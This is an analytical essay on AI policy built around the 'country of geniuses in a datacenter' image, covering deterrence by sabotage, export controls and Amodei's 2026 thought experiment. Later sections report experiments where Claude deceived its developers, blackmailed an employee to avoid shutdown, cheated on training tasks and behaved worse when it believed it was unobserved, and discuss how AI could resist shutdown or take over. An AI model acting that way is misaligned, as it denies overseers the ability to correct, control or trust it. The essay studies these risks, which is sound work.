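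Anthropic wanted the next summit to concentrate on three issues, including keeping democracies ahead in AI so that authoritarian countries couldn't use it to establish global military dominance. To that end, it asked governments to pay more attention to the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, to cybersecurity, and to using AI to defend free societies.

Its next demand concerned security risks from the technology itself. Some were familiar, such as terrorists using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Others involved AI acting on its own. Anthropic cited its own research showing that models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals if developers don't train them very carefully. More than 16 companies had committed to safety plans before the summit. Anthropic wanted governments to enforce transparency about those plans and to help measure the dangers, along with outside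 evaluators.

In its last demand, Anthropic used the phrase again, saying that a country of geniuses could bring the largest change to the global labour market in history. It asked governments to measure AI's economic effects, as the company had begun to do with data on how people used its models, and eventually to make sure that everyone shared in the gains.

These are moderate requests for such a dramatic comparison. If a state full of geniuses were about to appear, foreign ministries would want to know who governed it, what it wanted, and whether it would keep an agreement. Anthropic's requests don't address these questions directly, although its warning about deceptive models comes fairly close to the last two. Anthropic was mostly concerned with which existing countries would be ahead. The comparison works better for employment, because a new country of cheap and brilliant workers would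 disrupt wages elsewhere even if it had no foreign policy.

### The submission to the White House

When the Trump administration was collecting proposals for its AI Action Plan a month later, Anthropic (2025) submitted ten pages. The submission also uses the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" twice, and offers it as a useful way to picture powerful AI, which the company expected as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

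The submission's definition, which comes before the comparison to a country, keeps most of Amodei's list but leaves out the millions of copies and their speed. An official who read only the submission would have seen a definition that fits one very capable remote worker, then a comparison to a country, with no explanation of where the population came from. The omission is strange because without the numbers the comparison is only a figure of speech.

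The date also became firmer with repetition. In a summary of the submission on its website, Anthropic gave the date as "late 2026 or early 2027" and attributed it to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which was far less definite.

Most of the submission concerns national security. Anthropic argued that powerful AI would arrive during the current administration and be a "critical national asset", so the government should be able to test it, protect it from theft, keep adversaries from building their own, and supply the electricity it needs. Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, which tested models for dangerous abilities, and to give testers access to classified computers. It proposed secret channels between AI companies and the intelligence agencies, faster security clearances, and tighter export controls on chips. It also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for the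 AI industry by 2027, when it expected training a single leading model to take about five gigawatts.

The image makes the power target easier to accept, because people expect a country to use a lot of electricity, but it is less helpful on theft. A spy can't steal a country, but one who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run the whole population of geniuses. Anthropic warns, without using the image, that the theft of even one leading model could seriously harm the entire system of export controls.

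The document's evidence for testing concerns a danger that one malicious user with one model could pose, rather than massed AI. It reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's newest model at the time, had become more useful for parts of biological weapons development, and that R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered most questions about making such weapons even when the person asking was clearly malicious.

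Anthropic uses the phrase to introduce only one request, which is for better economic statistics. It asks, for example, that the Census Bureau's survey of how Americans spend their time include questions about AI.

The tone had also changed since Paris, presumably because the audience was different. Anthropic now wrote about American dominance over China and other adversaries where it had earlier written about democratic societies. It dropped the warning about deceptive models and addressed loss of control only by requesting a study of what it might take to keep "highly agentic models" secure and under sufficient control.

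The administration published its plan in July, and Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of it, including faster permits for data centers and power, wider use of AI in government, and more safety testing. The company said many of the recommendations reflected its own, but the United States still needed strict export controls and transparency standards. It's hard to know how much the "country of geniuses" image influenced the plan, because the White House could have wanted more data centers for other reasons.

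### Why a state might sabotage its rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published *Superintelligence Strategy* in the same month as Anthropic's submission. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Their main argument does not use Amodei's phrase, but it relies on the same reasoning about copies. They treat AI agents as a workforce that a country can enlarge by adding chips, and they imagine a developer copying one excellent AI researcher 10,000 times. That is a far smaller population than Aschenbrenner's, but they think it might be enough to set off very rapid progress.

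"Superintelligence Strategy" uses the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research carried out entirely by AI systems, with each generation designing the next. Suppose that the United States is about to start one and China is a few months behind. A lead that short hardly matters in ordinary competition, but in a recursion the United States might use it to reach superintelligence, and with it weapons that could defeat even a nuclear-armed opponent.

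China then has reason to act before the project succeeds, since it might be unable to act afterwards. American promises of peaceful use wouldn't reassure it much, because it couldn't enforce them. It also has to consider that the Americans might lose control of a superintelligence, which would endanger everyone, including China and America's allies.

A state could also act against such a project. A data center for leading models costs billions of dollars and gives off so much heat that it is difficult to hide or bury. The companies' security is poor, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few vulnerable firms. A state could begin with spying and covert tampering, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the buildings as a last resort. Protecting against all of this would take years and slow the project down.

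The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that neither side could expect to complete a bid for dominance, so both would have reason not to attempt one. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction. They want states to make it more stable by agreeing on which projects would provoke an attack, keeping data centers open to inspection, and not fortifying them.

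### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes MAIM as probably the most widely discussed answer to the risk that a race to superintelligence ends in preventive war. Much of the discussion has been critical. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to several critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Their reply brought Amodei's phrase into the argument, saying that a state would be justified in disrupting a rival's attempt to build an exclusive country of geniuses, "in this case, military geniuses".

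Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise what seems to be the most damaging objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND. They point out that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or sabotage destroys it. If that is the whole penalty, the threat of sabotage can't deter anyone, because any chance that the sabotage fails, however small, makes carrying on a better bet than stopping.

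Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats are useful even against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. Both points may be true, but they explain how other states could slow or identify such a rival rather than deter it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is more persuasive when it suggests that states threaten only the riskiest kinds of development, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own. A state that avoided these could keep its data centers and the rest of its AI industry, while a state that pursued them might lose it all. A state would then lose much less by stopping than by being attacked. But this only works if other states can tell when one has begun such development.

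AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that monitoring a rival's AI progress is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. A satellite can see a large data center and estimate how much power it uses, but it cannot easily tell whether the data center is running 10,000 AI researchers or 10,000 AI customer service agents. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that progress comes in small steps. A company might hand over its research to AI gradually, with no single step that seems to justify a war, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable.

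Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopted MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work before the inspections exist, and states that distrust each other enough to plan sabotage may be slow to let inspectors in.

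They also argue that a vague red line can still deter rivals. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid.

The example supports vagueness but raises a problem for the rest of the scheme. Sabotaging a major American data center would be an attack on American infrastructure, so the US threat that protects the grid might also protect the data center. Wildeford and Delaney make this objection, citing the 2018 US nuclear policy. They suspect that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case China's threat of sabotage isn't credible.

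Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance. They argue that China was only about six months behind in early 2025 and could probably steal the best models, and that states could protect their nuclear forces well enough to strike back. A commenter defending the paper agreed that nobody would have much reason to attack if the gap stayed small. The worry was that a recursion could turn six months into an enormous difference in ability.

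Much of the remaining dispute is about the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney list the conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, including knowing who attacked and being sure of being able to hit back, and find most of them missing for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja call this a misunderstanding of the scheme, because a state would sabotage a project to stop it, not to punish an attack. They compare such sabotage with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

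The comparison with Iran is more accurate but less comforting. Attempts to stop Iran's nuclear program escalated from sabotage to air strikes, which is what MAIM is supposed to prevent, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Hendrycks and colleagues make a good case that states would be tempted to sabotage one another. Their case that this temptation would lead to a stable peace is much weaker and depends heavily on agreements that don't yet exist.

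### A new power or an asset

In this argument, China has two reasons to fear an American superintelligence: the Americans might control it, or they might fail to. The other texts contain the same ambiguity but rarely separate the two cases.

If the developer or its government controls the AI, the AI is an asset. Like an oilfield or an air force, it makes its owner stronger, and the danger comes from what the owner decides to do. If nobody controls it, the AI is a new power whose aims may differ from those of every existing state. Anthropic's phrase in Paris, "an entirely new state", suggests a power of this kind, while its phrase in Washington, "critical national asset", does not.

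A policy that makes sense if AI is an asset can be reckless if AI is a power of its own. An asset is worth acquiring before a rival does, so a race for it may be dangerous, but somebody can win. If AI is a power of its own, the first country to build it may simply lose control of it. Aschenbrenner's argument from the Gulf War depends on the billions of automated scientists working for the side that built them. He knows this isn't guaranteed, and wants a lead of about two years partly so that the United States has time to pause and make sure, but the lead only helps with this if the country is willing to pause.

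The effect of theft also depends on whether the AI is an asset or an independent power. Stealing an asset shifts the balance of power towards the spy's country, but stealing a system that nobody can control spreads the problem to that country, and its government ought to be as worried as the one that was robbed. Rivals therefore have more reason to cooperate against an independent AI power than to share an asset, and Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this when they expect even allies to object to a reckless project.

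AI could also be something in between, like a mercenary army that strengthens its employer for years and then turns on him. A government couldn't tell which it had just by counting copies or measuring their intelligence, since a loyal population and a disloyal one might perform equally well. It would need evidence about what the systems do when their instructions conflict with their goals before it could know whether 50 gigawatts of new power would supply its own forces or someone else's.

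## The 2026 essay that put the image before a national security adviser

In January 2026, Amodei turned this uncertainty about loyalty into a thought experiment. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a country with obvious abilities and unknown intentions, and asks the reader what would be worrying about it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called the essay a must-read, though more for its remedies than for its warnings.

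Amodei asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a literal country of geniuses appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. The country has 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and they think ten times as fast as people in other countries. The adviser has to assess the situation.

Amodei admits that the analogy isn't perfect, because the geniuses could be anything from completely obedient to alien in their motives. This is a large concession, since an adviser assessing an ordinary new country would have diplomats and spies to help find out what it wanted. Amodei's adviser knows the population's abilities but nothing about how it will use them. So Amodei goes through the possibilities, and the country has a different role in each.

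### One country in five roles

Because the country might be an enemy, the adviser has to ask whether it shares human values and whether it could dominate the world through better weapons, hacking, propaganda or manufacturing. Amodei uses the mild term "autonomy risks" for this danger of losing control.

If the geniuses follow instructions, they are mercenaries, and the worry is who might hire them. Amodei argues that mass killing takes both motive and skill, and that few people have both. Someone who could release a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a good career to lose, while the disturbed loner who shoots up a school couldn't make a biological weapon. Even organised groups have struggled to make one. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola. A genius for hire would give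 the loner the skill of a trained biologist, and he would have less reason to hold back from using it.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that few violent people would bother. A biological attack might infect the attacker, takes months of patience, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many killers have. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he thinks the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and a few years. To illustrate with invented numbers, if ten million people have access to a system that makes an attack possible, and each has one chance in a hundred million of carrying one out in a given year, the chance of at least one attack is about 10% in the first year and 39% over five years. If each has one chance in ten billion, the five-year figure drops to 0.5%. The risk depends heavily on this rate, and nobody knows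 which of the two is closer to the truth.

The country might also have an owner, such as a dictator or a rogue company. Amodei compares a war against that owner to a war between humans and mice, and he worries more about one owner controlling all the geniuses than about terrorists renting a few. He explains in a footnote that anyone who wants to seize power has to overcome everyone else, so the danger comes from those who are already strong. Someone who only wants to destroy things can be weak if attack is easier than defence, so the danger of destruction grows with the number of people who might try.

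Even if the country threatens nobody and simply trades, it could put many people out of work. Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. When machines took over farming, farmers moved to factories, but he doubts that workers can move this time, because an AI with general mental ability will be good at the new jobs too. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Amodei argues that it may not protect workers, because if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny costs of dealing with them could outweigh the gain.

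He also expects extreme concentrations of wealth. He puts the value of all labour at $60 trillion a year. A company that supplied a quarter of that labour at a fifth of the human price would take in $3 trillion a year (60 × ¼ × ⅕), and he thinks the resulting personal fortunes could run well into the trillions.

Finally, the country might cause upheaval even if everything else went well, because the world would change so fast. Amodei wonders whether AI might invent a religion and convert millions of people, or whether people might let an AI tell them what to do and say at every moment. He offers these as examples of a kind of trouble that nobody can list in advance, and an adviser could probably do little about it beyond keeping watch.

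### Is the country dangerous whatever it wants?

Amodei concludes that the situation is clearly dangerous. He doesn't set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it seems to go like this:

Premise 1: If the country is hostile, it could conquer the world.

Premise 2: If it obeys whoever hires it, terrorists could use it to kill on a huge scale.

Premise 3: If it obeys a single owner, the owner could dominate everyone else.

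Premise 4: If it is peaceful, it could still wreck the economy or change the world too fast.

Premise 5: One of these must be the case.

Conclusion: The country is dangerous, whatever its motives are.

The word "could" is a problem here. If something bad could happen in every case, it follows that something bad could happen, but that is true of almost any new country. To find out how dangerous this one is, the adviser needs to know how likely each case is and how likely it is to end badly:

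total risk = sum over all cases of (chance of the case) × (chance of disaster in that case).

For example, one adviser might think there is a 10% chance that the country is hostile and a 50% chance that it would win if it were, which makes a 5% chance of conquest. Another might say 1% and 20%, which makes 0.2%. Both accept everything in Premise 1, and their estimates differ by a factor of 25. (The cases also overlap, since a country could hire out some of its geniuses while others plotted against their employers, so a careful adviser couldn't just add the results up.)

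Amodei gives no such numbers and says that nothing in the essay is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". His remarks still suggest that he is less confident about the deadlier risks. He would bet "pretty strongly" that the labour market won't adjust as it did in the past. He thinks there is a serious risk of a major biological attack within some years. About a rebellion by the AI, he says only that the risk is real and measurable but far from certain.

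In Amodei's most quoted sentence, a competent official ranks the country above every threat of the past hundred years, including the Second World War and the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union. Amodei introduces the peaceful country as "not a security threat" in any of the earlier ways, so the ranking has to rest on the country as an enemy, a mercenary force or a possession. For those cases, he argues mainly that the danger is possible and would be enormous.

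There are good reasons to argue this way. Security officials often plan around what a foreign power can do, because its intentions can change faster than they can build defences. A small chance of conquest may also deserve more attention than a large chance of something milder. If an adviser puts the chance of conquest at even 1%, it would be absurd to shrug, as Amodei accuses many US policymakers of doing. His argument shows that a government should investigate urgently, but whether the threat is the worst in a century depends on what the investigation finds.

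The question is also one-sided, since he asks the adviser only what to worry about. A real adviser would want to know whether the geniuses might become allies or cure cancer.

### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, had given the US Senate a similar list ten months earlier. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), was based on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. He also opened with a sudden arrival, asking what the government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could, at the touch of a button, produce the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1% of human ones. By June he was using an image closer to Amodei's. He compared AGI to a team of geniuses working in tandem, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National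 Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave.

Mitre begins with "wonder weapons". An AI might be so good at finding holes in an enemy's computer defences that whoever had it first could attack and leave the enemy unable to hit back. His next problem is that AI might more slowly change what makes armies strong in general, for example by helping those who search for hidden forces more than those who hide them. Here he points out that in military history, adopting a new technology well has mattered more than inventing it first.

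He also worries about a "malicious mentor" that explains to amateurs how to make dangerous weapons, though he notes that knowing how to build a weapon isn't the same as building it. His fourth problem is that an AI might act independently enough to count as an actor on the world stage, and might even resist being turned off. The last problem is instability, since countries racing to build AGI might misjudge each other and start a war. What they believe about AGI could matter as much as what it can do.

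| Country's role for Amodei | Closest problem for Mitre |
|---|---|
| Enemy | AI as an independent actor |
| Mercenaries | Amateurs with dangerous weapons |
| Someone's possession | Wonder weapons; shifts in military power |
| Peaceful trader | None |
| Source of upheaval | None |
| None | War caused by the race to build AGI |

The overlap suggests that Amodei guessed fairly well what a national security official would say about the country as an enemy, a mercenary force or a possession. It isn't fully independent support, because people at Anthropic and RAND follow each other's work, and Amodei had modelled his 2024 strategy on a RAND paper. Amodei starts with the geniuses' own intentions, whereas Mitre starts with the advantage a state might get from AI and puts independent AI only fourth.

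Instability is the most important thing missing from Amodei's list, and the form of his thought experiment helps to explain why. His country appears all at once, so nobody has time to fight over it beforehand. In Mitre's version, states can see AGI coming and might go to war over a system that doesn't exist yet or doesn't work. An adviser who prepared only for Amodei's five worries could miss that danger completely. (He does discuss the race between democracies and autocracies later in the essay, but mostly as a reason for democracies to win it.)

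Mitre also recommends steps the adviser can take before the "country of geniuses" arrives. He wants officials to understand the current technology, try it out in military settings, and have plans ready for contingencies such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. These steps are modest, but officials can take them without first determining what the geniuses would want.

### How many people is that?

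Mitre's million programmers are a much smaller workforce than Amodei's country. Multiplying the number of instances by their speed gives a simple comparison in person-equivalents. At 10 times human speed, one million instances do as much thinking as 10 million people. At 100 times human speed, 50 million instances do as much as 5 billion people, which is close to the world's working-age population.

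| Instances | Speed compared with a human | Person-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 times | 10 million |
| 1 million | 100 times | 100 million |
| 50 million | 10 times | 500 million |
| 50 million | 100 times | 5 billion |
| 50 million | 200 times | 10 billion |

The essay allows all of these readings, and they differ by a factor of a thousand. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes a speed of roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In the thought experiment, he says that AI can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" and, in the same sentence, that the country takes ten actions for each of ours. He doesn't explain how the two figures fit together.

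Delays in the outside world could reconcile them. Suppose that a person doing some task spends a share *w* of the time waiting for things that can't be hurried, such as a delivery or a reply, and spends the rest thinking. If an AI thinks *s* times faster, it finishes the whole task faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*).

An AI that thinks 200 times faster than a person (*s* = 200) would get through its work ten times faster if waiting took up about 9.5% of the person's time (*w* ≈ 0.095). That may be about right for programming. If waiting takes up half the time, as it easily could in a laboratory, the AI would be just under twice as fast, and thinking even faster would hardly help.

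It is also unclear what the 50 million refers to. Dean's forecast a year earlier also came to 50 million, but that figure was the number of copies multiplied by their speed. If Amodei meant a similar total, it already includes speed, and multiplying by ten would count speed twice. If he meant 50 million separate instances, the country is at least ten times larger.

A count of person-equivalents does not distinguish numbers from speed. Ten million people at normal speed and one million at ten times the speed do the same amount of thinking, but in a crisis the smaller, faster group is more dangerous. If a government takes a week to agree on its response to a cyberattack, attackers who think ten times faster get the equivalent of ten weeks to plan their next move, and attackers who think two hundred times faster get almost four years.

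The sum also assumes that the instances can work without help, which in 2026 they often couldn't. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reported an OpenAI finding about the AI agents that its researchers use. Over the previous six months, more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. People also did most of the high-level planning. If 500 million person-equivalents worked around the clock on six-hour tasks, and every second task needed one intervention, they would finish 2 billion tasks a day and people would have to step in a billion times. Powerful AI would by definition need much less help, but until AI reaches that point, the
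size of the country is limited by the number of available supervisors as well as by the number of chips.

These uncertainties weaken Amodei's case less than one might expect, because some of the dangers don't require a large population. Mitre thought that a million excellent programmers might upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. A terrorist group would need only one genius with the right knowledge. The size of the population matters most when the country acts as an enemy or is controlled by a dictator, since conquering and running the world would take a great deal of work.

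### Could it take over?

Amodei thinks the country would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. Its people could divide their work among software, hacking, research on physical technologies, diplomacy and building relationships. He points out that people once had the same worry about Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and infers that a much more capable country could do what they might have done. Both countries failed, but their opponents were about as intelligent as they were.

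They also had armies, while the geniuses have no bodies. Amodei replies that the geniuses could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and help to develop robots. He adds that they may not need bodies at all, since people already do a great deal of work for someone they have never met. In a footnote he notes that AIs could manipulate large numbers of people into helping, or pay them.

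The argument is convincing about how the country could begin a takeover, because criminals already recruit strangers online and a patient genius would be better at it. It is less convincing about how the country would complete one. The geniuses run on chips that people make, in buildings that people supply with electricity and cooling. Until robots could do all that work, an AI government would need millions of people to keep cooperating, and some of them would know how to turn the machines off. It could cause chaos with stolen cars, but it couldn't use them to make chips. Amodei doesn't estimate how long it would take to build enough robots, although that time determines how long a government has to react.

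Amodei questions some people's expectation that AIs will keep each other in check as rival human powers do, with others defending us if one group of geniuses turned hostile. He says that AI companies train their systems in similar ways, so the same fault could appear in all of them, and that most systems may derive from a very small number of models. Even a small hostile group might win if it used weapons that are much easier to attack with than to defend against.

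His point about shared faults is strong. Suppose ten AI guards watch for a dangerous plan, and each has a 10% chance of joining the plot. If their choices are independent, the chance that all ten join is one in ten billion. If they are copies of one model and all react the same way, it is 10%, and the other nine guards add nothing. Real systems would be somewhere in between. But similarity can also help. If training makes one copy trustworthy, it probably makes most of the others trustworthy too, and a developer who fixes a fault can fix it in the whole population at once, which no human country can do.

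Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his response to the essay, where he argues that humans keep a rough balance of power only because of human limits. A person can be in only one place at a time, relies on others who may not cooperate, and eventually grows old and dies. AIs have none of these limits, and copies of the same model might coordinate almost perfectly. He also thinks Amodei is too cautious about the country's chances of taking control, which it would probably gain without even trying, by earning a growing share of the world's wealth.

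### Would it want to?

For Amodei, this is the main question, and he rejects the two simplest answers. One, which he attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that an AI would never do such a thing because its makers train it to follow instructions. On this view, people don't worry that a robot vacuum cleaner will murder someone, so they shouldn't worry about an AI either. Amodei replies that developers don't have that much control over their models, in which they have already seen deception, blackmail, cheating and strange obsessions. He says that training a model is more like growing something than building it.

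The essay describes experiments that Anthropic ran on its model Claude. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived and undermined the company's employees. When they told Claude they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employee who controlled the switch, and models from other companies often did the same.

In the last experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks but gave it tasks on which it could cheat. It cheated, apparently concluded that it must be a bad person, and began to behave badly in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, to help them find weaknesses in the tasks, so that cheating no longer implied it was bad.

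Critics say that researchers design such experiments to produce bad behaviour. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used real training tasks. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that such behaviour can arise. An adviser would also need to know how often it would arise in a finished model, and the reply gives little evidence of that.

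Testing finished models may not settle the matter either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and when Anthropic's researchers altered the internals of a test model so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. The adviser therefore can't assume that a model will behave as well in use as it did in testing.

The opposite answer is that a powerful AI will inevitably seek power. In Amodei's version of this argument, developers train a model on many different tasks, such as writing apps, proving theorems and designing drugs. More power helps with nearly all of them, so the model learns to seek power in general. When people then use it in the real world, it seeks power there too, at the expense of humans.

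He objects that this is a vague argument about incentives which people mistake for a proof. He thinks it assumes that a model pursues a single narrow goal with perfect consistency. Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead learn a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they are trained on, and that later training mostly selects among those characters. Drawing on his own experience, he says that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat theories about them turn out to be wrong.

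That doesn't reassure him much, because a messy mind can be dangerous too. A model might imitate the rebellious AIs in science fiction. It might decide that humanity deserves to die for what it does to animals, or come to believe it is in a video game where the aim is to defeat everyone else. He thinks each of these stories is unlikely to be exactly right, but that if a system is intelligent, acts on its own, sticks to its plans and is hard to control, some of its odd behaviour may eventually be catastrophic.

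In effect, Amodei has replaced the pessimists' argument for danger with one that supports a lower probability. An adviser who accepts his argument should think the country might be hostile, for reasons nobody can predict, rather than expect it to be hostile, as the pessimists do.

### Has he described the pessimists fairly?

Mowshowitz agrees with much of the essay but calls Amodei's account of the more pessimistic argument a clear strawman. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, who says he uses examples of an AI with one goal only because they are easier to explain. An AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would be just as dangerous, since power is useful for all of these goals.

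Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals doesn't matter, so Amodei's word "single" is a mistake. But Amodei also doubts that models pursue any set of goals so consistently, and allowing for more goals doesn't address that doubt. Mowshowitz replies that a system could follow rules or try to be virtuous and still conclude that it would be good to have more power. He also expects the messiness to fade as AI improves, just as people who become very good at something tend to get closer to the best way of doing it.

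Both replies are plausible, but they are predictions about systems that didn't yet exist. Amodei's evidence has the same weakness, because he studied the models of 2025 and the country in his thought experiment consists of something far more capable. He should probably be more cautious about using findings on current models to reject an argument about much stronger ones.

Mowshowitz has a better complaint about tone. Amodei accuses unnamed people of "doomerism" and of thinking about AI in a quasi-religious way. Some activists may deserve that, but the label also gets applied to people with careful reasons for thinking the risk is high. Mowshowitz quotes Harlan Stewart, who says Amodei can always deny having meant any particular critic because he doesn't name his opponents. Mowshowitz adds that it is odd to complain about science fiction in an essay that opens with a scene from the film *Contact*.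 He also objects to the term "autonomy risks", because it makes the possibility that everyone could die easy to ignore for readers who don't want to hear it.

Mowshowitz's most important criticism is that the geniuses would soon build better AI, a point forum readers had already made about the 2024 essay. He thinks the country wouldn't remain a nation of 50 million long enough to raise questions about jobs, and that humanity would already have passed the point of no return by the time the adviser had gone through the list.

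Amodei writes near the beginning that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, and that within one or two years AI might build its successors on its own. He later warns that this could give the leading country a lead that nobody can close. But his thought experiment leaves this out and keeps the country's population and abilities fixed while the adviser thinks. A fixed country is easier to reason about, and if people can't handle 50 million geniuses, they certainly can't handle their more capable successors. But keeping it fixed also makes the situation look more stable than he expects it to be.

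(Mowshowitz was less worried about the date. He gave powerful AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, though he wrote this before the mathematical results of the following autumn.)

### The same country, fifteen months later

Amodei kept his 2024 definition but put the reader in a different role. *Machines of Loving Grace* treats the reader more or less as a research planner who has a supply of brilliant workers and wants to know how much they can get done in 5 to 10 years. In the 2026 essay, the reader is a security official looking for threats.

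Amodei deliberately left the geniuses' motives out of the first essay. He remarked there that if an AI didn't respect laws and ethics, "we're back to talking about risks". The 2026 essay takes up those risks. Its geniuses may be obedient, hostile, insane or convinced that they are playing a game.

Amodei also became more pessimistic about the prospects of ordinary workers. In 2024 he thought comparative advantage would keep people useful for a while, perhaps even a little past the arrival of the country of geniuses. By 2026 he was using the country of geniuses to explain why comparative advantage might not keep them useful. In 2024 he had also called yearly growth of 20% in poor countries "a dream scenario". In 2026 he recalled suggesting that 10 to 20% might be possible, but he no longer mentioned poor countries and immediately asked what such growth would mean for people without jobs.

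The two essays differ most in how much the physical world slows the geniuses down. Amodei wrote in 2024 that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and much of that essay is about what limits it. The 2026 definition still includes the warning that slow software and slow physical processes may hold the copies back, but he rarely applies it to the dangers. He imagines swarms of millions or billions of armed drones without asking how many factories they would need or how long those would take to build. When he does mention delays, such as companies' slow adoption of AI, he says they "merely buy us time".

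A pessimist about security could defend this, because it is prudent to assume that an enemy will overcome obstacles and not to promise patients a cure before the trials are over. But the obstacles are the same in both essays, and they should still slow an army more than they slow hacking or persuasion. An adviser with limited time should probably start with hacking and persuasion.

In an earlier footnote, Amodei played down the effect of AI that improves AI. In 2026 he made it central to his argument, writing that the process had already started and would speed up rapidly. He had more evidence by then, since AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, but he doesn't say whether diminishing returns, his earlier reason for doubt, still applied.

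In January 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI could be one or two years away. His earliest date had slipped by about a year since the first essay, though he had become more confident that it would come soon. His definition of powerful AI also sets a very high bar, and an error about the year would not necessarily make him wrong about the danger. An adviser can easily postpone preparing for a threat that is always one or two years away, but a government that waits for the "country of geniuses" to appear will have to do all its planning at a tenth of that country's speed.

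## Who owns the country: export controls and the contest with China

Before the geniuses arrive, a government can at least decide who gets the chips to run them. Amodei calls keeping chips from China perhaps the most important single action available. In this part of his argument, the geniuses obey their owner, and the danger comes from the state that owns them.

### What DeepSeek did and didn't change

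The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and to the machines that make them, since October 2022. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on hard reasoning problems. The share price of Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, then fell by about 17%. DeepSeek reported spending only about $6 million to train V3, the model R1 was built on. If that was enough to build a competitive model, chip controls seemed pointless.

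Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the low cost was roughly what people should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. He counted V3's somewhat weaker performance than the leading American models as another factor of two, so it should have cost about an eighth as much as those models had a year earlier. He judged that V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older.

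Cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips either, because companies spend the savings on training smarter models. He expected AI that was better than almost everyone at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000. American companies would certainly have the millions they needed, so the important question was whether China would too.

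If China got the chips, it and the United States would both have what Amodei now called "countries of geniuses in a datacenter". He doubted that this "bipolar" world would stay balanced, since China could put more of its talent into military uses and had a large industrial base to manufacture the results. If China didn't get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might turn their lead into a lasting one.

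The remark about industry is one of the few places where Amodei treats manufacturing as decisive in a contest between rival "countries of geniuses". It also slightly weakens his argument, because if manufacturing matters that much, an American lead in AI counts for less than the word "unipolar" suggests.

### The argument in four steps

Over the next year and a half he filled in the rest of the case, which comes to something like this:

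1. A state without comparable AI can't defend itself against a state that has it.
2. AI helps to build better AI, so a lead may become permanent.
3. Chips are the bottleneck, and China can't yet make enough good ones.
4. Denying China chips therefore gives democracies time to build powerful AI carefully and still get there first.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei enlarged the imagined country to 100 million geniuses, twice as many as in January. He assigned ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science, leaving half the population free. A nation with such an AI population, facing a rival even three years behind, could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

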